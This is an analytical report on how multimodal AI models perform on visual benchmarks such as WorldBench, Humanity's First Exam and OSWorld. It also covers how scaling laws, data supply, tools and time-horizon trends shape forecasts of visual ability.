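A score also depends on how many attempts a model gets. This matters on *WorldBench* (Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2026), a test of 2,000 images, from animals to web pages, chosen to cover as many visual concepts as possible. The team wrote a four-option question for each image and revised it until at least one leading model got it wrong.

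Of the 15 models Yin and colleagues tested, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored highest, at 64.0%, and the best open model, Qwen3.5-VL-27B, scored 56.6%. No model exceeded 75% in any of the seven subject areas. These scores understate how well models do on ordinary questions, because Yin and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly.

*Visual Harnesses Are Compositional Generalizers* is an October 2026 study of model size and tools by researchers in a residency programme at the AI company Prime Intellect. They used WorldBench to test four Qwen models, with 4 to 397 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They recorded how many questions each model answered correctly on one try, and how many it answered correctly at least once in eight tries. 杨 (2026) summarised the results for the Chinese outlet DoNews in *研究提出 Visual Harness 视觉框架* ("Study proposes the Visual Harness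 framework").

Without tools, larger models solved a larger share of problems in one try, but the share solved within eight tries stayed roughly the same. The researchers concluded that increasing a model's size mainly makes its answers more reliable and does little to extend the range of problems it can solve.

That conclusion is doubtful if the questions kept WorldBench's four options. A model that guessed at random would get 25% of them right on one try, but 90% right at least once in eight tries, so the eight-try score gives a lot of undeserved credit to a model that guesses often. Suppose a small model can solve 40% of the questions, guesses at random on 30%, and always repeats the same wrong answer on the rest. It scores 47.5% on one try and 67% in eight. A larger model that can solve 58% and guesses on only 10% scores 60.5% on one try and also 67% in eight. The flat eight-try score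 would hide an 18-point increase in the share of questions the model can solve. The Qwen models also came from two generations, so size was not the only difference between them.

The study's other finding concerns a visual harness, software that lets a model crop, enlarge and measure parts of the original image. A vision encoder loses fine detail when it turns a whole image into tokens, and cropping lets the model process one part again. The tools also let the model divide a hard question into easier ones. Zhang and Khattab (2026) had argued in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers* that a good harness makes each step resemble something the model has learned to do.

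With the harness, the Qwen models solved clearly more questions in eight tries, but their one-try scores stayed the same or fell slightly. Answering more randomly could have the same effect. If a model began guessing on 10% of the questions, all of which it had always got wrong before, its eight-try score would rise by 9 points but its one-try score by only 2.5, and a few new mistakes elsewhere could cancel out that smaller gain.

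GPT-6 Luna's results are more convincing. These are its scores at the highest reasoning setting:

| | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on one try | 57.1% | 63.5% |
| Correct at least once in eight tries | 75.4% | 82.4% |

If the 7-point gain in the eight-try score had come only from guessing on questions the model had always got wrong, the one-try score would have risen by about 2 points. It rose by 6.4, so the tools must have helped the model find correct answers. Both scores improved at medium and higher reasoning settings, where the model used the tools more often and in longer sequences. But the model solved many of the previously unsolved questions in only some of its eight attempts.

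### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) studies the same difference between occasional and reliable success on questions that most people find easy. One question shows mugs of coffee and asks how many at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The exam has 544 prompts in families of four, each with an original question and close variants. The team kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which again makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions.

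Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family of prompts, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

The errors cluster in a small number of question families. If a family counts as solved only when a model answers each of its four variants correctly on all four tries, the model needs 16 correct answers. A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors at random, would solve only 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher because a model reliably handles most kinds of question in the exam and repeatedly fails on a few.

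Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 98.5% and 100% on solving a family at least once in four tries, but between 18.6% and 92.4% on consistency. Better models were therefore mainly more consistent, as in the Prime Intellect study. The exam can't show whether they could also solve more kinds of problem, because almost every model already solved nearly all the families at least once.

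Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. This is probably because a model can recheck a calculation in words but can't recover a visual detail it never registered. The exam excludes outside tools, so models couldn't enlarge unclear parts of an image.

### Knowledge and reading

Visual benchmarks test several abilities, and scale, tools and longer reasoning affect each to a different degree. Larger models do clearly better on questions that require knowledge, as Li found with obscure facts. Longer reasoning can help a model use a fact it has stored but can't supply one it never learned.

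A search tool can help models answer questions about images. The questions in *VistaHop* (2026) require a model to start from an image and look up further information in several steps. Search raised the average one-try score of seven models from 8.8% to 13.6%. Letting them crop the image as well raised it to 22.0%, so visual detail seems to have held them back more than missing information. However, *VistaHop* did not test cropping without search, and part of the second gain may have come from better-targeted searches.

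Li and colleagues' fits showed that reading text and charts depends more on multimodal training data. Cropping should help too, since small print is among the first things to become illegible in a reduced image. Longer reasoning probably helps most after the model has read the values correctly, for example to compare two bars in a chart.

As of June 2026, no model had scored above 75% on WorldBench's questions about documents, charts and tables. Models may have read the words correctly in some of the questions they failed. For example, the question about the neon sign requires a model to keep track of each letter's position and colour, so it could read the whole sign correctly and still fail.

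### Spatial perception and reasoning in several steps

Spatial perception includes counting, locating objects and comparing them. Yin and colleagues found that models often fail at counting and draw conclusions without looking closely at the image. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions on tasks from reading to following moving objects, also reports that models are consistently weak at tasks people find easy.

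Larger models do better at some kinds of perception, though size may not be the main cause. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) tests how well models judge the appearance of materials. Models with 27 to 38 billion parameters tended to outperform smaller ones, and recent Qwen models outperformed the older LLaVA, which the team attributes partly to better vision encoders. People did significantly better than the models at matching materials, but most of the larger models equalled or beat people on questions without a reference image.

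The largest gains from tools are in visual reasoning over many steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games that test how efficiently a player finds a solution. *VISTA* (2026) describes a harness that stores, in original form, every image the model has seen and lets the model look at them again. The harness raised Claude Opus 5.0's score from 40.68 to 100. The model completed all 25 public games and needed 57.4% fewer actions than people playing for the first time.

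The harness did not change the model's weights, so the model's training loss was the same at both scores. A visual memory is also not the only way to get such a result. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.5% with Opus 5 and a harness designed for coding. Much of the improvement may therefore come from organising a long task better, which would also help with text.

More steps do not help indefinitely. On *VistaHop*, SenseNova-MARS-32B scored 16.2% with up to 6 rounds of reasoning and tool use, and 26.3% with up to 10. With up to 16, it made more tool calls but scored 25.5%. On WorldBench, models that reason before answering did better than those that don't, but more reasoning tokens did not always raise the score.

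Most of these tests can't separate the ability to see a detail from the ability to reason about it. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tries to do so by excluding every question whose answer becomes obvious in a close-up of the relevant part of the image. It also excludes questions that need specialist knowledge or calculation. If cropping tools raised scores on such a test as much as they do on WorldBench, they would have to be helping models reason as well as see.

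## What forecasts assume and how they change

Few published forecasts treat visual ability separately. Those that do depend on an assumption about what drives it, such as that a token of image data is worth as much as a token of text. Changing that assumption changes the forecasts a lot.

### How much image and video data there is

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 report by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, around 30 times as much as the largest training sets known at the time. Images and video would add roughly 400 trillion. This figure assumes 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, with each image or second counting as 22 text tokens. Audio might add another 50 to 100 trillion.

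Epoch AI writes in its summary that multimodal data could plausibly triple the supply of training data, and later that visual data would allow training runs ten times as large. These claims are consistent because compute grows as the square of the data when model size and data grow equally, so three times the data allows runs nine times as large. But the central figures, an increase from 500 to 900 trillion tokens, would allow runs only about three times as large.

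The number of tokens per image matters far more. Epoch AI took the value of 22 from an unusually efficient tokenizer and gives a range of 2 to 290. The table applies different values to the same 20 trillion images and seconds of video:

| Tokens per image or second | Total visual tokens | Compared with the text supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (bottom of the range) | 40 trillion | 0.08 times |
| 22 (central estimate) | 440 trillion | 0.9 times |
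| 256 (Shukor and colleagues' models) | 5,120 trillion | 10 times |
| 1,024 (the multimodal model Chameleon) | 20,480 trillion | 41 times |

The pictures are the same in every row, so a larger total doesn't mean that a model can learn more from them.

Epoch AI's estimate was higher in 2025. Its report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, says that multimodal data might increase the public supply of data tenfold or more. Existing images would be enough for this at 256 tokens each. According to the report, the increase also depends on whether training on these data would improve valuable abilities to a matching degree. This is uncertain, because models were still worse than people at visual questions simpler than those in text benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists recent work from April to November 2026 on chips, data centres and inference, but no newer estimate of multimodal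 data.

A model that predicts only text has far fewer images to learn from, because it can't learn from a picture without accompanying words. The figure of 10 trillion images comes from an estimate that people take about a trillion photographs a year, and many of those probably stay on their owners' phones. The 100 billion image-text pairs that Wang and colleagues collected from the web are 1% of that figure. Video without text is more useful to models that also predict images, and *Beyond Language Modeling* describes it as largely untapped.

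Epoch AI expected electricity to run short before data, at training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOPs. However, its estimated range for the data limit started at 6 × 10^28 FLOPs, so data could run short first.

### Trends in computer use and video

Forecasters can also extend past trends without explaining what caused them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares horizons across nine benchmarks. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to over 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where a model operates programs or websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is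 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months each, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind.

METR suggests that even domains with horizons of seconds to minutes may reach days or weeks within five years. This forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Over five years, a horizon of 2 minutes would grow to about 13 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to about 1,100 hours if it doubled every four. The forecast also assumes that developers can keep increasing whatever has driven progress so far. If progress came from better language backbones, for example, it would slow when text ran short, and the slowdown could not be predicted from the past trend.

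The estimate for visual computer use is also among the least certain. It comes from one benchmark, OSWorld, in which models carry out tasks such as editing a slide on a Linux desktop. METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, as it does for software tasks. Suppose every task takes a person two minutes and a model's score rises from 25% to 73%. Under METR's assumption, the horizon grows 11-fold, from 34 seconds to 6 minutes. If each doubling in length multiplied the odds of failure by only 1.35, the horizon would grow about 125-fold for the same scores.

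Poor vision may not be the main reason for the short horizons, since horizons were also short on WebArena, where models can read a web page's structure as text. OSWorld did trace 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests trouble with locating things on a screen.

Other visual domains show no common rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR could not calculate a meaningful horizon for questions about videos, because longer videos are hardly more difficult. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. For another benchmark, CG-Bench, METR counted only the length of the relevant segments. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of that length, a drop that could be due to chance.

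METR's current results, published on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Forecasters therefore can't use the main trend to measure visual ability.

### A survey that included a visual benchmark

Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, described a survey in which 421 people predicted AI progress during 2025. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OSWorld was the only one of its five benchmarks that involved using a screen. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress?* compares the forecasts with the results. These are the four benchmarks with percentage scores:

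| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

(While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.)

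Respondents predicted only about three quarters of the actual rise in OSWorld scores, even though half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the error in the median forecast.

But the higher score does not necessarily reflect better vision. Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld and found that a model can complete about 15% of its 361 tasks using only text commands, and can replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. Together these tasks make up 45% of the benchmark, so a model that scores 72.6% must have solved at least half of the remaining tasks, which do require a graphical interface. Even for these tasks, some agents can read a text description of the interface instead of looking at the screen.

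The OSWorld test also changed during the forecast period. In July 2025, its developers revised most of the instructions and scoring rules, and they have since changed another 10% of the instructions. About 10% of the tasks still have serious errors. If the revisions corrected tasks that had been impossible, part of the apparent progress came from changes to the test.

Another forecast was too optimistic about OSWorld. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a predicted OSWorld score for August. An agent based on GPT-5 exceeded that score on 3 October, according to *Checking in on AI-2027*, but it relied on extra computation at answer time, making ten attempts at each task and choosing among them. The scenario was further off on software. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading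 AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, when the best actual score was 74.5%.

This record covers only one benchmark and one year, but it shows that forecasters can be roughly right about a score without knowing which abilities produced it.

### How much the exponents change a forecast

A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year will have 100 times as much in a little over three years. How much more multimodal data the developer should then use depends on the exponent for the best number of tokens:

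| Study and loss | Token exponent | Increase in tokens | Increase in model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, words in captions and web pages | 0.314 to 0.378 | 4 to 6 times | 24 to 18 times |
| Shukor and colleagues, average of text and multimodal data | 0.47 | 9 times | 11 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, captions and image codes | 0.50 | 10 times | 10 times |
| *Beyond Language Modeling*, image generation in dense models | 0.63 | 18 times | 5.5 times |

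The studies define compute and loss differently, so the four rows do not all measure the same quantity. Wu and colleagues count only the compute used on multimodal tokens and use a smoothed training loss. Shukor and colleagues count all the compute and average the losses on held-out data, and *Beyond Language Modeling* uses a diffusion loss. Both definitions of compute give the same growth rate if the ratio of text to multimodal data stays fixed, because multimodal compute and total compute then both grow 100-fold. If the developer changes the ratio, the two growth rates differ.

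The highest exponent describes image generation, so it is the least relevant to a model that outputs only text. The realistic spread is therefore closer to a factor of two than to the factor of four in the table.

The exponent also determines how much compute a given supply of data can support. Doubling the supply of multimodal tokens would support about 3 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.63, 4 times with 0.50, and 6 to 9 times with the exponents of Wu and colleagues.

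Even at the highest exponent, developers would not run out of captioned images on the web within three years. At 256 tokens per image, a developer who now trains on 1 trillion image tokens uses about 4 billion images. An 18-fold increase would require 71 billion, fewer than the 100 billion image-text pairs that Wang and colleagues collected. This comparison does not show whether the additional images would teach the model anything new.

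### How much the content changes a forecast

The following calculation is an illustration, because nobody has measured what share of a large image collection is new to a model. It uses a data exponent β of 0.51, which Khandelwal and colleagues fitted to their image loss. This exponent is not comparable with the token exponents in the previous table.

Suppose a developer trains on ten times as many tokens by adding nine times the original amount. If only a fifth of the added tokens carry new content, the effective data grow by a factor of 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. If all the added tokens are repeats, the effective data can at most double, according to the repetition formula for images. The last column uses 0.335, the lower exponent from Shukor and colleagues' average loss.

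| Added tokens | Growth in effective data | Data term removed (β = 0.51) | Data term removed (β = 0.335) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fresh | 10 times | 69% | 54% |
| One fifth new, the rest worthless | 2.8 times | 41% | 29% |
| All repeats | 2 times | 30% | 21% |

With the higher exponent, removing 69% of the data term would take 10 times the original tokens if all the added data were new, but 46 times if only one-fifth were. A forecast based on the token count alone would greatly overestimate the improvement.

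The middle row may be too pessimistic, because tokens without new content can still help a model learn. If they worked like repeated passes over the useful tokens, the effective data would grow 5.4-fold, cutting the data term by 58%. The total loss would fall by much less than any of these percentages.

Khandelwal and colleagues used their law to plan the training of a hypothetical model under this kind of shortage. The model has 120 billion parameters, of which 29 billion are active, and a budget of 15 trillion training tokens. Its developer has 15 trillion unique text tokens, 1 trillion image tokens and 0.5 trillion audio tokens, and cares equally about all three. According to the law, the developer should use only 9.7 trillion of the text tokens and go through the images 2.6 times and the audio 5.3 times.

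By their formula, the 2.6 trillion image tokens would count as only 1.8 trillion fresh ones, but the developer would still gain more from them than from the unused text. This estimate extrapolates to 75 times as many tokens as the team used in its largest run, and it assumes a model that also generates images.

### Four conditional forecasts

The rival accounts of multimodal scaling lead to different forecasts, each with its own input to track:

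| If progress follows | Input to track | Likely bottleneck | What improves first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal tokens | Fresh image and caption tokens | Compute, then captioned images | Recognising common things, reading documents |
| New knowledge | Distinct objects and facts with enough examples of each | Rare and specialised material | Unusual objects, places, languages and diagrams |
| Variety of tasks | Visual skills that captions don't teach | Questions with verified answers | Counting, position, finding things on a screen |
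| The language backbone | The backbone's scores on text tests | High-quality text | General questions, and tasks that a model can partly solve through text or code |

If tokens drive progress, adding more data of the same kind should produce steady gains that developers can predict from small runs, with the largest gains on documents, as in Li and colleagues' fits. This forecast would fail if a developer kept the backbone and the mixture fixed, trained on ten times as many fresh tokens, and got much less improvement than predicted from the smaller runs. Wang and colleagues found flat results on standard tests, but they held the total amount of training constant, so their results don't refute the forecast.

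If new knowledge matters most, scores on common objects should level off while scores on rare ones keep rising. Progress on any single rare concept would be slow, since Udandarao and colleagues found that each further gain of the same size takes ten times as many examples. Developers could speed it up by searching for underrepresented material instead of collecting more at random. The forecast would be wrong if models trained on equal numbers of tokens but very different numbers of distinct concepts scored the same on tests of rare concepts. It would also be doubtful if paraphrases of old captions helped as much as captions of new images.

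The forecast based on task variety implies uneven progress, with each skill jumping after developers add examples of it to the training data. DatologyAI's curated data had this effect, improving object location far more than counting. Such data is hard to produce because either a person has to check the answers or a program has to generate them along with the images. The forecast would be weakened if models learned to count from ordinary captions that rarely mention numbers, or if extra examples of old tasks helped as much as the same number of examples of new ones.

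If the backbone matters most, visual scores should rise with each new text model, even when the visual data stay the same. But this source of progress could weaken within a few years. Epoch AI reports that text training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, a developer starting from the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 would reach 500 trillion in under three years.

To test this forecast, a developer could swap in a clearly better language model as the backbone, repeat the same visual training, and compare each model's scores with and without the images. If the images didn't raise the new model's scores more than the old one's, the forecast would be wrong about visual ability. The high share of perception errors in *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that better language models don't solve every visual problem.

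Commercial developers usually change all four inputs at once, so separating their effects requires controlled experiments. A research team could start from one baseline and change a single input in each series of runs, at several budgets. One series would add fresh data of the same kind, another would add distinct content at a fixed token count, a third would add new visual skills for the same images, and a fourth would use a better backbone.

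### Weighting the forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't know which account is right can average the conditional forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, most of them by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that 86% of the winners in a survey of forecasting bots from autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. The losers may have done the same, so that figure alone doesn't show that combining helps, but most of the other research in the review supports the practice.

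Suppose a developer plans to use ten times as many multimodal tokens. Only a fifth of the added tokens will have new content. The developer will add no new kinds of task but will switch to a better backbone. A forecaster wants to predict how much the average visual score will change.

Under the token account, Li and colleagues' fits imply a gain of 4 points. Their formula depends on the logarithm of the amount of data, so with 2.8 times as much effective data, the gain under the knowledge account is 4 × log₁₀(2.8), or 1.8 points. The task account predicts no gain, because the tasks stay the same. The 5 points for the backbone are an assumption, as are all the starting weights:

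| Account | Predicted gain | Assumed weight | Weight after an actual gain of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal tokens | 4.0 points | 20% | 12% |
| New knowledge | 1.8 points | 30% | 50% |
| Variety of tasks | 0 points | 20% | 32% |
| Language backbone | 5.0 points | 30% | 7% |

The weighted forecast is 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 5, or 2.8 points. The four predictions have a weighted standard deviation of 1.9 points around that average. If we also assume that each prediction has an error of about 2 points, the total standard deviation is √(1.9² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. A gain of zero or of 5 points would therefore not be surprising.

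The last column shows how the forecaster would update the weights if the score rose by 1 point. The forecaster multiplies each account's starting weight by how probable that result was under the account, assuming normally distributed errors, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. Knowledge and task variety gain weight because they predicted a small increase. A single result shouldn't settle which account is right, because a plan that changed the inputs differently might favour another one.

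The weights should also depend on the ability being forecast. For example, task variety should get more weight for counting, and new knowledge should get more for identifying an obscure building.

Several inputs may matter at once, as they do in Li and colleagues' formula, but averaging the accounts assumes that only one is right. A forecaster who expects gains from both the backbone and the extra data should give that combination its own weight as a separate possibility. By Li and colleagues' formula, the combined gain would be less than the full 9 points.

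### What lies outside all four forecasts

Some progress doesn't depend on any of these inputs, and tools can matter more than all of them. Image-cropping tools raised GPT-6 Luna's one-try score on WorldBench by 6.4 points without further training. If the forecaster in the example gave a 50% chance that the next test would allow tools with a similar effect, that would add 3.2 points, more than the whole weighted forecast. The benefit varies by model, and the Qwen models' one-try scores did not improve. Epoch AI notes that agents with tools for running code score considerably higher on OSWorld than agents limited to the graphical interface. A forecast of a benchmark score should therefore specify which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets.

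More reasoning at answer time can also bring a forecast forward. Epoch AI estimates that using ten times as much compute at answer time can substitute for a roughly tenfold increase in training compute. With training compute growing fourfold a year, that would equal about 20 months of progress. But the estimate does not come from visual tasks, and longer reasoning helps much less when a model has misperceived the image.

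Synthetic data, generated by models or programs, could ease several bottlenecks but would require more compute. Epoch AI considers a new model trained with ten times the compute used to train the model that generates its data. If the generator has N parameters, the new model has about √10 times as many, so training it takes about 6 × √10 × N, or 19N, operations per token. Generating a token normally takes about 2N operations, but Epoch AI assumes that the generator must reason ten times as long to produce good enough text, which brings the total to 20N. Generating the data would therefore take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total compute.

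For images, synthetic data should help most with task variety. A program that draws a scene has a record of every object in it, so it can provide correct answers to counting questions without a human check. Rare knowledge is harder to synthesise, because a generator can't supply a building's name if that name was missing from its training data.

New architectures can change the compute needed for a given loss. Brown and colleagues reduced it by a factor of 2.4 to 3.8 with a vision encoder, which is equivalent to about 8 to 12 months of growth in compute at fourfold a year. New architectures can also change the scaling law's exponents, and a developer would then have to refit the law before extending the forecast.
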